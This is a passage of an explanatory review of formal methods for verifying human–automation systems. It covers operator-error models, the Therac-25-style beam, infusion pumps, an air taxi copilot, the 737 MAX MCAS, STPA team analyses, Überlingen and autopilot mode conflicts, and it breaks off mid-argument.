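When human factors engineers design displays, procedures and training, they usually write down the steps an operator should take. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) turns such descriptions into task models with a notation called the Enhanced Operator Function Model. Each activity can have conditions for when to start it, when to repeat it and when it is complete. It also has a rule for the smaller steps it contains, such as "do all of these in order" or "do exactly one of these". A program translates the task model into a form that a model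 checker can search together with models of the machine and its display.

So far, the modelled operator always follows the plan. An analyst could add errors by hand, but the check would then cover only the errors that somebody had thought of. The 2012 method adds them automatically. It uses a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, which sorts errors by what an observer would see, not by what went on in the person's head. At each action in the task, the modelled operator can now do any of the following:

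- perform the correct action
- leave it out (an omission)
- perform it and then repeat it
- perform some other action that the machine accepts, either instead of the correct one or as well as it (an intrusion, or a jump to another part of the task)

These errors can combine. For example, an operator who swaps two neighbouring actions has skipped one and then gone back to it. A counter limits the number of errors in each run, because an operator with unlimited errors could do anything, which would make the task model useless.

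In the invented car, suppose the driver's task is to press the button at the first step of an alert or, if the alert is still on, at the second. The original car passes with no errors. It also passes with one omission, because the driver answers at the second step, but with two omissions it reaches Nobody. A driver who misses both steps while looking at a phone for ten seconds has made one mistake in the ordinary sense but two in this model. The meaning of "safe with up to one error" therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the task.

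### One wrong key on a radiation machine

Bolton and colleagues tested the 2012 method on a machine loosely modelled on the Therac-25. The operator presses X or E to choose the X-ray or electron mode, confirms the treatment data, and presses B to fire when the screen shows that the beam is ready. The safety property, in which G means "at every step", is

G ¬(beam fires ∧ power is at the X-ray level ∧ spreader is out of place)

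With an operator who makes no errors, the checker visited 1,648 states and proved the property in 0.9 seconds. With one error allowed, it returned a counterexample after 44 seconds. In the counterexample, the operator selects the X-ray mode by mistake, goes back, selects the electron mode and fires too soon. At that point in this model, the spreader has already moved out of place, but the power is still at the X-ray level. Zhang and colleagues later used this sequence in their robustness analysis.

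The operator's only error is pressing the wrong key. Everything the operator does afterward is the correct way to recover, so a designer who asked only whether that error was harmful in itself could easily miss the danger. When the researchers repeated the check with that slip excluded, the original design passed. No other single error in the model leads to this hazard.

The repaired design shows the beam as ready only when the power is at the correct level. It passed with up to four operator errors. With one error allowed, the checker visited 114,708 states, about 70 times as many as for the original design with an error-free operator.

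In separate tests on very small tasks, the number of states and the checking time grew roughly exponentially with the number of permitted errors, and faster when the operator had more actions to choose from. One task contained only two actions, but its model exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory when the operator could choose from 16 actions and make up to eight errors.

The method has two other gaps that matter for safety. It leaves out Hollnagel's timing errors, such as acting too early or too late. Also, when the task model has no next step, the checker stops exploring that path, whereas a real operator would probably improvise, start again or give up. The counterexamples would therefore not include a dangerous improvisation.

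### Errors as departures from the task

Some other methods generate errors from their causes, such as lapses of attention. These methods and the 2012 one found different problems, and each missed some that the other found. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, combine the two approaches. In their model, every activity and action is ready, executing or done, and the task's conditions determine when it moves from one state to another. An error is a departure from those rules:

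- In an intrusion, the operator starts something at the wrong time.
- In an omission, the operator skips something or stops before it is complete.
- In a restart, the operator begins an activity again without reason.
- In a delay, the operator fails to move on when they should.

The operator can also enter a wrong value or misremember something. Because errors can affect whole activities, an analyst could treat the distracted driver's failure to answer the alert as one omission instead of two.

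The combined method found the problem with the radiation machine and also one with an infusion pump that the 2012 approach could not find. In tests with up to 16 errors, the number of states grew linearly instead of exponentially. But the models can start out larger. For the repaired radiation machine with one error allowed, the combined method visited 685,632 states, about six times as many as the 2012 approach.

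Bolton and colleagues also applied it to an Apache helicopter whose pilot must get permission by radio before firing on a target. They first verified that a pilot who makes no errors never fires on a target on the friendly side of a border. They then ran 56 checks, each allowing errors in a different part of the task. The checks took just over 34 hours in total and found 39 errors, of ten types, that could lead to friendly fire.

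One type of error matched real incidents. The pilot remembers the wrong location, reads it out over the radio and receives permission to fire, although the helicopter is somewhere else. This finding is useful because designers could have the computer send the helicopter's actual position with the request. In another type, the pilot fires by mistake, which a better display of locations would not prevent. The researchers had no helicopter to test the new errors on, so those remain possibilities to investigate.

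### An infusion pump that was too big to check

An analyst can let the operator do anything the controls allow, which avoids having to choose a list of errors. In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass did this in the first phase of a study of the Baxter Ipump, which delivers pain medicine within limits set by a health worker. The pump has a small screen, a key lock and eight buttons.

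At this stage, the researchers were testing whether their model worked, so they checked the property that the pump never starts treatment with the correct prescription entered. They expected this property to fail, and a counterexample would show a way to program the pump correctly.

The first attempt produced no answer. The software needed more than 24 hours to convert the model into a form it could search, and then ran out of memory. To make the model smaller, Bolton and Bass removed several things:

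- all but a few of the possible prescriptions
- the choice of units (millilitres, milligrams or micrograms)
- the steps for clearing air from the tube, and the delivery of the initial dose
- the lock and the security code
- the blank screen that appears after three seconds without a button press, and the alert that follows if the operator still does nothing

The check then took about 5.9 hours and returned the expected counterexample. But the smaller model could no longer represent a nurse who enters the right number in the wrong unit, or one who ignores an alert. The researchers made these cuts to get the model to run, not because the missing behaviour was safe. An unconstrained operator can do anything the model includes, but that may be much less than a real operator can do with the pump.

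In the second phase, the researchers replaced the unconstrained operator with a task model for programming the pump. This helped limit the model's complexity, but verification took longer. The later study with generated errors used a pump model in which a single wrong entry could lead to the wrong prescription. The repaired design required a review of the prescription before treatment. With one error allowed, it passed after almost three hours and about 1.2 billion states. The proof does not cover two errors, such as a nurse entering the wrong dose and then approving it without reading it.

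### A pilot who does not answer

An analyst can also model a specific failure, such as an operator who gives no response. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* does this for an air taxi with a pilot and an automated copilot, extending work from 2021. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the copilot compares it with a laser sensor and an inertial sensor. When the sensor in use is unreliable, the copilot alerts the pilot and recommends another, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. The copilot uses these answers to learn which moderate errors the pilot wants to hear about.

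The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer every alert within a given time. When the researchers added a fault that makes the pilot stay silent, two requirements for the team failed.

One requirement failed trivially because it required the pilot to answer alerts, and the fault was that the pilot did not answer. This failure shows nothing new about the copilot, but engineers who expect unanswered alerts will need to rewrite the requirement.

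The other failure revealed a weakness in the design. If the sensor in use is unreliable, this requirement says that at least one of three conditions must be true: the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step. The counterexample has two steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | Sensor 1, unreliable | Sensor 1, unreliable |
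| Size of the error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Requirement | Met, because the sensor has only just become unreliable | Broken, because none of the three conditions is true |

At step 0, the copilot had recommended sensor 2, which was reliable, but at step 1 it was still using sensor 1, and the error had grown. The design should keep an unreliable sensor when the pilot has rejected the copilot's assessment, but here it also kept one when the pilot had said nothing.

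One remedy described in the paper is a rule that makes the copilot switch sensors by itself after five seconds of silence if the error is within a safety threshold. The copilot did switch sensors without the pilot's input in a flight simulator, but the researchers do not report repeating the formal check with this rule in the model.

Their learning experiments also relied on a pilot who always answered. This pilot was a script that called for a warning whenever the error reached a fixed value, and the copilot gained a point for agreeing with it and lost one for disagreeing. The experiments therefore don't show what the copilot would learn from a pilot who often stays silent or changes their mind. The proof doesn't cover this either, because the formal model doesn't represent how an answer changes later alerts.

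### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much can depend on an assumption about what pilots will do, though Boeing's safety assessment was a conventional engineering analysis, not a formal proof.

The MAX's new engines gave it a tendency to pitch its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes MCAS as an attempt to reproduce the feel of the previous model, the 737NG. When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor triggered it.

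According to a 2019 NTSB report, Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the stabilizer, counter it immediately with the control column and trim switches, and follow the existing emergency procedure if necessary. That procedure includes cutting off power to the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false sensor reading that moved the stabilizer also set off a stall warning and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

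Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Investigators in Ethiopia attributed the crash there to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, this does not justify the original assumptions, because a safety assessment also has to establish how likely pilots are to follow the procedures in time with several alarms sounding.

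Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, compare state diagrams of the two aircraft. On the 737NG, if a pilot moves the control column against the movement of the stabilizer, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor. But MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up, so on the MAX this switch had no effect on nose-down movement commanded by MCAS. The researchers identify three problems:

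- A pilot who pulled back on the column could not predict whether the motor would stop, because that depended on which system was moving the stabilizer, and the cockpit did not show this.
- The column always stopped automatic nose-up movement but only sometimes stopped nose-down movement. Displaying MCAS's commands would not remove this inconsistency.
- MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, paused for five seconds, and could then start again any number of times. Eventually the stabilizer could reach a position where the pilot was not strong enough to counter it by hand.

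The first of these is a user-model defect, but it also undermines the assumption about what pilots would do. A pilot trained on the 737NG could respond immediately by pulling back on the column, as Boeing expected, but the stabilizer would keep moving.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why the third problem matters. Suppose MCAS runs for 9 seconds at a time, and the pilot loses control once the stabilizer has moved 4 degrees. If the pilot cuts off the motor after 3 seconds, the stabilizer moves only 0.8 degrees. If the pilot is busy with other alarms and does nothing, it moves 2.4 degrees in the first 9 seconds, pauses for 5 seconds, and passes 4 degrees about 20 seconds after the start. Boeing later limited MCAS to a single activation, which in this example would keep the total at 2.4 degrees however long the pilot took. Both designs could be proved safe by assuming that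 the pilot responds within 3 seconds, although only the original design's safety depends on that assumption.

The re-analysis came after the crashes, so it does not show that analysts would have found these problems beforehand. It also does not estimate how quickly pilots respond. Still, drawing the diagrams required only knowledge of the design, and anyone who compared the two aircraft this way could have seen the change to the floor switch.

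Mica Endsley told a US hearing that the design and certification of the MAX had not followed human factors standards, according to a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2020). Endsley pointed to a lack of necessary displays, training and understanding of the automation. Guidance on such matters already existed. An FAA circular from 2013, quoted in *MCAS Certification a Human Factors Failure* (Spangler, 2019), aims to help crews "detect and manage errors that do occur". According to *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024), government agencies, academics and standards writers had known before the accidents that severe design flaws could occur in commercial aircraft.

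In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law that directed the FAA to make manufacturers consider "realistic pilot response times" in safety assessments of significant design changes. The law addresses the assumption directly, but someone still has to decide which times are realistic. A realistic time may be a few seconds for a pilot who faces one clear warning, and much longer for one who faces five warnings that seem to conflict.

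### Estimating how likely errors are

All the checks so far treat an error as either possible or impossible. An engineer with 39 possible errors to fix may also want to know which are most likely. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add probabilities from an established method for predicting human error called CREAM. It distinguishes errors of observation, interpretation, planning and execution. For each kind, the probability of an error is

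P = 10^(C + a·s² + b·s + c), up to a maximum of 1

The constants C, a, b and c come from data on human performance. The score s is based on nine working conditions, such as available time, experience and the quality of procedures, and equals the number that help the person minus the number that hinder them. For execution errors, the constants are C = −2.412, a = 0.0065, b = −0.286 and c = 0.4079. The probability is about 0.09% when s is 4, 1% when s is 0, and 18% when s is −4, so the estimate depends heavily on how an expert judges the conditions.

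The researchers tried the method on the cash machine problem, in which customers take their money and leave their card behind. They set s to 4 because most people know cash machines well. An exact calculation ran out of memory after more than 24 hours, so they used statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from random runs of the model. With 25,000 runs, each estimate took about 37 seconds.

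When the machine paid out the money first, customers left their card in about 4.5% of runs, and they left the card, the money or both in 7.3%. When it returned the card first, the second figure fell to 6.4%. Errors remained because the probabilistic model, unlike the earlier analysis based on the customer's goals, includes many other ways to make a mistake.

The 4.5% figure is close to the roughly 5% that experiments have found for this type of error on other tasks. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. Bolton and colleagues think the estimates for the cash machine may be too high, and argue that accurate relative probabilities matter more than exact values. That is reasonable for choosing between two designs, but not for showing that one design is safe enough.

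Very rare errors also need many more runs. If 25,000 runs contain no failure, an analyst can be 99% confident only that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 5,400. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion runs, or 79 days at the speed of the cash machine study. The result would still be no more accurate than the error probabilities in the model.

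A more serious problem for safety is that this model draws each error separately, with a fixed probability throughout the task, when errors often have a common cause. Suppose a driver in the original invented car has a 1% chance of missing each step of the alert. If the two omissions are independent, the car reaches Nobody after 1 in 10,000 alerts. But if the driver misses the first step because they are asleep, they will almost certainly miss the second too, and the rate is closer to 1 in 100. In the 737 MAX, the false sensor reading that set off MCAS also set off the other warnings, so the machine's fault and the pilots' difficulty had a common cause. The 2021 method can't represent that connection because it doesn't yet include random behaviour by the machine or its surroundings.

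### Choosing how much to assume

Analysts can use these models of the operator together. Bolton and colleagues suggested in 2012 that analysts first use an unconstrained operator to check the properties that must hold whatever the person does. For properties that depend on what the person does, analysts would then use a task model without errors, and then gradually increase the number of errors allowed.

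The order is useful because a design that passes the first stage, as the repaired car does, needs no assumption about the operator. If a design fails it, engineers can ask whether the machine could handle the situation alone, as the air taxi's copilot could by changing sensors. Sometimes the machine can't, because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, a pilot can always crash an aircraft.

If a design needs the operator's help, the number of permitted errors should reflect what could go wrong together, not just what the computer can handle. Probabilities can then help engineers decide which problems to fix first. Engineers still need to test the assumption that people will respond in time, using real operators and every alarm that the real fault would set off.

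## Decisions and authority shared between person and machine

A person and a machine can fail as a team even if every operator responds within the time the engineers assumed and each member does what its specification requires. A necessary decision may be missing, come too late, no longer fit the circumstances or contradict another member's decision. Verification can reveal these errors only if it checks the members together, using a model that includes the delays between them and the orders each can give.

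### How a decision can become unsafe

Method 3, the third step of STPA+, gives designers a list of such problems to work through. Sun and Fleming apply it to any controller, whether that is a person, a machine or a team. They argue that every controller has to make three decisions. When a car merges, the controller has to:

1. decide the constraints, by watching the traffic to find a stretch of road and a time window in which merging is safe
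2. decide the control reference, which is the target to aim for, such as an exact place and time to merge
3. decide the control action, which is how to steer and accelerate to reach the target.

Any decision can become unsafe even if no component has failed. There may be no option that satisfies all the constraints. Sun and Fleming call a decision "previously safe" if it was safe when the controller made it but became unsafe because something changed. A decision has "unsafe timing" if it comes too late for the rest of the system to carry it out. With "time coupling", the right decision depends on how long the system takes to respond. Their example is pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's delayed corrections make an aircraft's swings worse.

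| Problem | Constraints | Control reference | Control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision | Traffic is dense, with no safe gap before the lane ends | The only gap requires more acceleration than the car has | The target has to change, but no action is safe during the delay before the new target takes effect |
| Previously safe | Traffic tightens after the driver has found a gap, or a hole in the road throws the car off its heading | Traffic tightens during the merge, the speed limit drops, or a downhill stretch makes the car too fast | An air traffic controller has given an instruction, but then the required spacing changes or a gust blows the aircraft off course |
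| Unsafe timing | The driver finds the gap just before the lane ends | The target comes too late for the car to reach it in time | The command comes too late for the vehicle to carry it out |
| Time coupling | Not applicable | The controller calculates the target from the car's present state, but the car will respond later | The controller ignores the delay between the command and the response |

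Sun and Fleming also name a fifth problem, "wrong math", in which the algorithm that calculates the decision is incorrect or inadequate. They leave it out because most work in control theory and formal methods already aims to get the mathematics right. That is reasonable for software, since a checker can find a faulty algorithm in the model but not a delay that the model omits. It is less convincing for human controllers. A driver who misjudges the speed of an approaching car has also calculated wrongly, an error that control theory can't rule out.

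To handle the problems in the table, Sun and Fleming define 33 main sub-decisions and 12 enabling ones, which form a "reference architecture". Engineers would adapt this template to their own system. The 2022 paper leaves the details of the sub-decisions to later work. Designers can use the list of problems to examine an existing controller, but the paper doesn't give them enough detail to build a new one from the template.

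### A prompt that comes at a safe time

In the earlier merging example, the car may start to merge only between 2 and 6 seconds. Suppose the automation finds the gap and the driver steers. At 4 seconds, the car displays "Merge now". A driver who acts at once starts safely, but one who takes 3 seconds to respond starts at 7 seconds, after the gap has closed.

The car's specification could be to prompt the driver only when it is safe to start merging, and the driver's could be to start within 3 seconds of a prompt. If the model treats the prompt and the start of the merge as a single step, the checker finds that every merge starts when it is safe and approves the design. If the model allows a delay of up to 3 seconds, the checker finds a counterexample in which the car prompts at 4 seconds and the driver starts merging at 7, when it is no longer safe, even though both have met their specifications.

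If drivers take between *a* and *b* seconds to respond, the car has to prompt them between 2 − *a* and 6 − *b* seconds. For drivers who take between 0 and 3 seconds, the prompt has to come between 2 and 3 seconds. For drivers who take between 1 and 6 seconds, no prompt time is safe for all of them, because their response times vary by 5 seconds and the gap lasts only 4. A driver who always took 5 seconds would be easier to design for, although the car would have to prompt them before the gap opened.

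The delay also affects how the car should calculate the gap. In Sun and Fleming's notation, the controller starts to work out a target at t₁ and generates the control action at t₂, and the vehicle starts to follow the target at t₃. When the delay is too long to ignore, the controller should use the situation it predicts for t₃ rather than the one it observed at t₁. In the merging example, the vehicle behind is 85 metres back at 4 seconds, and a calculation made at that point shows the merge finishing with 40 metres to spare. If the merge doesn't start until 7 seconds, the vehicle behind will catch up before the merge is over.

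A controller can't correct its decision instantly either. With a 3-second delay, a new target chosen at 5 seconds has no effect until 8 seconds, when the car is already too close to the end of the lane. If the car withdraws its prompt, the driver also needs time to notice. One remedy is to let the car steer once the driver agrees, and make it check the gap again just before it moves, as the UN rules for driver assistance require. If a slow driver agrees after the gap has closed, the car then stays in its lane instead of colliding, but it still needs something safe to do before the lane ends.

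### When several controllers can act

Method 3 doesn't separate the members of a team, so it has no row for two members who contradict each other. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), a doctoral thesis at MIT, extends STPA to cover such cases. The extension, STPA-Teaming, describes a team by seven features of its structure, such as who supervises whom, and nine "dynamics". *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) lists the nine, which include sharing authority, transferring it, changing who is in charge, and keeping the members' understanding of the situation aligned.

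Analysts use ordinary STPA to check whether one controller's action is unsafe, and STPA-Teaming to check combinations of controllers' actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two actions, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Another eight cases cover the order in which the controllers start or end their actions.

For the merging car, the two actions could be steering into the main lane and braking. In one of the 16 combinations, the driver steers into the gap while the automation brakes because the lane is about to end. Each action would be reasonable alone, but together they put a slowing car in front of a fast one. In another combination, neither the driver nor the automation brakes because each leaves braking to the other.

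The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 4,096 for three controllers with four actions. Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that groups cases at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying as a team, STPA-Teaming found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This suggests that STPA-Teaming's extra questions are useful, although any second analysis may find something new. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, later applied the method to aircraft that must keep a laser beam pointed at each other. That analysis also found scenarios in which coordination was at fault, but the system was still an early concept, with no operating record to check the scenarios against.

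The problem may become more common. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already in use. They caution that their sample doesn't represent all systems.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) examines a course in Norway in which trainee drone operators alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks to up to three drones, and the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. Operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was a command or came from a peer without authority over them, particularly while switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. A model in which every command is clearly labeled would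 miss this confusion.

### Who should make which decision

Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by comparing ways to divide the work before they settle on one. Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) do this for an advanced rotorcraft in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*. They use STPA to derive the control responsibilities that safe flight requires. They then compare ways of assigning those responsibilities to the pilot or the automation, and list the benefits and drawbacks for safety and human factors.

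Poh (2025), in *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, shows the steps in more detail for the management of air taxi traffic over a city:

1. STPA produces a dangerous scenario. The traffic management system receives a warning of a possible collision but is busy with other conflicts and does nothing.
2. The scenario leads to requirements. The system must resolve every conflict it identifies, and it must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage.
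3. The requirements lead to responsibilities, such as "prevent conflicts", together with the commands and feedback that each one needs.
4. The designer draws up options. In one, traffic management on the ground prevents conflicts, and in the other, the aircraft do. Four other responsibilities stay with traffic management in both.
5. The designer applies STPA to each option. A dangerous scenario that occurs in only one option becomes a reason to prefer one over the other, while a scenario that occurs in both doesn't help with the choice.

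The comparison produced three criteria: how well the system decides when several conflicts occur at once, how quickly it responds in crowded airspace, and how vulnerable it is to communication errors. Poh counted 19 benefits and drawbacks in total, against 9 in the earlier literature, for which he cites two studies. The largest difference was in feedback and other inputs, where Poh had five and the earlier literature had none. But a designer with a longer list won't necessarily choose the safer option. The designer still has to weigh the items, and the method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

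According to the NASA slides *Enabling novel collaborative control paradigms for HMT in eVTOL* (2025), methods that divide work by substituting a machine for a person can make people's abilities and limits look the same in every design. A pilot who has been steering for an hour is probably more ready to deal with a gust than one who has spent the hour watching the automation steer. So a designer who moves steering to the automation also has to reconsider how well the pilot can do the remaining tasks. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) call for a body of knowledge, built on relevant, reproducible research, for new divisions of work in electric aircraft.

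The law limits the choice too. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight no matter how much automation is in use. Pilots can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but they can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. A design can therefore assign "prevent conflicts" to the automation while the pilot remains legally responsible for any collision, so the pilot needs enough information and time to overrule the machine.

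### Decision loops that run at different speeds

After the designer has divided the work, the person and the machine each follow their own decision cycle. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the two cycles side by side, each with the stages observe, orient, decide and act. The analyst marks every point where one cycle passes something to the other and asks what could go wrong there.

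The analyst asks questions about the person, such as whether they are using the machine's output as its designer intended, and about the machine, such as whether a small change in its input causes a large change in its output, or whether its performance falls off gradually near the edge of the conditions it was built for. The analyst then traces each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

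The paper's example is an imaginary AI system that recommends where an air traffic controller should fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. In December 2023, a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency, and this incident inspired the example. The recommended sequence might keep changing, or the controller might need too long to understand it. After a few such experiences, the controller might ignore the recommendations altogether or accept them without understanding them.

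Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI updates its recommendation every 5 seconds and the controller needs 8 seconds to check one. Both are working as specified, but each recommendation is out of date before the controller has finished checking it. Engineers could make the AI hold each recommendation for 20 seconds, but then the controller might accept one that was safe 15 seconds ago and no longer is. Neither problem would appear in a model that treats "recommend and accept" as one step.

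Larwood and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real system, and they don't claim that their questions are exhaustive. Analysts can use the method to find the delays and misunderstandings that a formal model should include, but it doesn't supply numbers for them.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb. The Tupolev's crew descended. TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they did too.

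Rungta, Brat and colleagues, in *Aviation Safety*, rebuilt the situation in Brahms, a language for simulating people and machines at work. The simulated pilots and controllers have beliefs about the world, and their activities take varying amounts of time. As in the accident, one controller covers two workstations with a reduced radar system and no working phones, and also has to handle a late flight to another airport.

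TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the predicted collision, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend. The researchers ran the simulation ten times and counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a collision.

| When the controller intervened | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the traffic advisory | 3 | No collision, because TCAS took the Tupolev's descent into account and told the Boeing to climb |
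| Between the two advisories | 5 | Two collisions, two misses by just over 100 feet and one by more than 200 feet |
| About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | Misses by more than 600 feet |

In both collisions, the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot to descend just as TCAS issued its resolution advisory. The Tupolev was still the higher aircraft, so TCAS directed the Boeing to descend. The controller's order was the same in every case, but the aircraft missed each other when the Tupolev began its descent 5 seconds before the advisory or 4 to 5 seconds after it.

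The late interventions look safest only because of the assumption that, in those runs, the Tupolev crew would obey neither TCAS nor the controller and would fly level. Rungta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the real crew would have done.

The researchers then adapted the simulator to search the possible timings systematically. Each run took about 15 minutes, and trying every duration would probably have taken weeks, so they used only the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity. About a third of the runs ended in a collision. The researchers had deliberately recreated the conditions that led to the accident, so this proportion doesn't estimate how likely the accident was. A search with only three durations per activity could also miss a collision that depends on a coincidence of a few seconds.

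In the ten simulations, the controller always finished handing over the late flight after the resolution advisory, whereas in the accident the handover came before the traffic advisory. The search also found runs with the earlier handover. In some of these, the controller noticed the conflict and resolved it, but in others the aircraft still collided, so the late flight can't be the whole explanation.

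Not everyone at Überlingen followed the rules. According to Rungta and colleagues, the regulations told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. But that rule doesn't stop a controller from giving a contradictory order, and the simulated controller takes the TCAS advice into account only after the pilots report it. Rungta and colleagues argue that certification treated TCAS as if it controlled the aircraft, when it actually gives pilots an instruction that overrides the controller's. A proof that TCAS keeps aircraft apart if both crews comply would not cover a conflicting order from the controller.

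### Predicted conflicts tested on pilots

A formal model can predict where a person and a machine will come into conflict, but only an experiment can show what people do when that happens. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) used both to study an autopilot they had designed.

A Petri net is a diagram of places joined by transitions. Tokens mark the places that currently apply, and a transition can occur only if every place leading into it has enough tokens. The researchers used one token for the autopilot's actual mode and another for the mode the pilot is aware of. Both tokens move when the pilot changes the mode, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes it and the pilot doesn't notice. A transition that needs both tokens in the old mode can then no longer occur, and is called "dead". A program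 can search for dead transitions, so the analyst doesn't have to list every possible mismatch between pilot and machine.

The search found three potential conflicts, all near the aircraft's maximum speed. The researchers included all three in a 15-minute simulator flight, which they tested with ten general aviation pilots who had 55 to 12,000 hours of experience. Before the test, the pilots had to explain the autopilot's behaviour from memory and then spent an hour training in the simulator, where they practised recovering from all three situations. They also knew that the test would include abnormal events.

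| What the pilot wanted | What the autopilot did | Faced it | Noticed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To level off below an aircraft 600 feet higher | Climbed, to keep the speed down | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| To climb to 11,000 feet and level off | Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the climb continued | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| To descend to 5,000 feet | Levelled off, because the speed protection called for a climb but the selected altitude was lower | 9 | 8 | 1 |

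Pilots resolved a conflict if they stayed within a set distance of the intended altitude or path. The limit was 100 feet above the level-off altitude in the first situation and 500 feet in the other two.

The model identified all three conflicts by the same pattern, and nothing in it suggested that the results would differ so much. The pilots' explanations afterwards gave reasons for the differences. In the first situation, they were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the second, they were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target altitude. In the third, almost all of them noticed that something was wrong, but only one reported understanding it. The others thought the autopilot had failed.

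Response times didn't fully explain the outcomes either. In the second situation, pilots took between 3 and 37 seconds to take their first relevant action, although they only had to press the autopilot button. Two pilots who acted after 6 and 9 seconds still went outside the limit, while two who took 25 and 26 seconds did not. A model that counted responses within 10 seconds as successes and slower ones as failures would have been wrong about all four pilots.

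The experiment supports the model's predictions, but it was small, every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, and the pilots were less used to automation than airline crews. More importantly, Pizziol and colleagues built the flight around conflicts the model had predicted, so the experiment couldn't show how many others the model had missed. They don't claim that the method finds every conflict.

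Pizziol and colleagues suggest that designers first consider changing the autopilot's logic. That won't always work, since every existing autopilot disconnects when the aircraft goes too fast. In this simulator, however, the overspeed alarm silenced the disconnection alarm because the system couldn't play both at once. A display could explain what the autopilot has done and why, which might have helped most in the third situation. They also recommend recurrent training, but these pilots had practised all three recoveries just before the test.

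## Differences between the verified model and the built system

Engineers can describe the hazard, the surroundings and the operator correctly, prove that the design is safe, and then build a system that differs from the design. In Jackson and Zave's formula, the machine then fails to satisfy the specification S, and the proof can't reveal this because it assumes S.

The built system can differ from the verified model because different people write the model and the software, because a tool mistranslates one into the other, or because the software keeps learning after the proof is finished. A study of an air taxi recorded several errors of the first two kinds.

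### A pilot and a software copilot

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) designed a software copilot for an air taxi whose human pilot always has the final say. They studied two scenarios. In the first, which the later study with the silent pilot reused, the GPS is unreliable and the copilot checks it against a laser sensor (lidar) and an inertial sensor. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the pilot aborts the landing, and the copilot suggests other places to land.

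The verification had two parts:

1. The researchers wrote contracts for the pilot and the copilot in AGREE. The pilot has to respond to every message about an unreliable sensor. The copilot has to keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. From these contracts, AGREE proved nine properties of the team, such as that the sensor in use doesn't change if the pilot disagrees.
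2. The researchers wrote the copilot itself as a set of rules in Soar, a cognitive architecture. They also wrote a program that translates Soar rules into a model for nuXmv, a model checker. They then ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

With P for the pilot's contract, C for the copilot's contract, T for a team property and K for the copilot's software, the argument is

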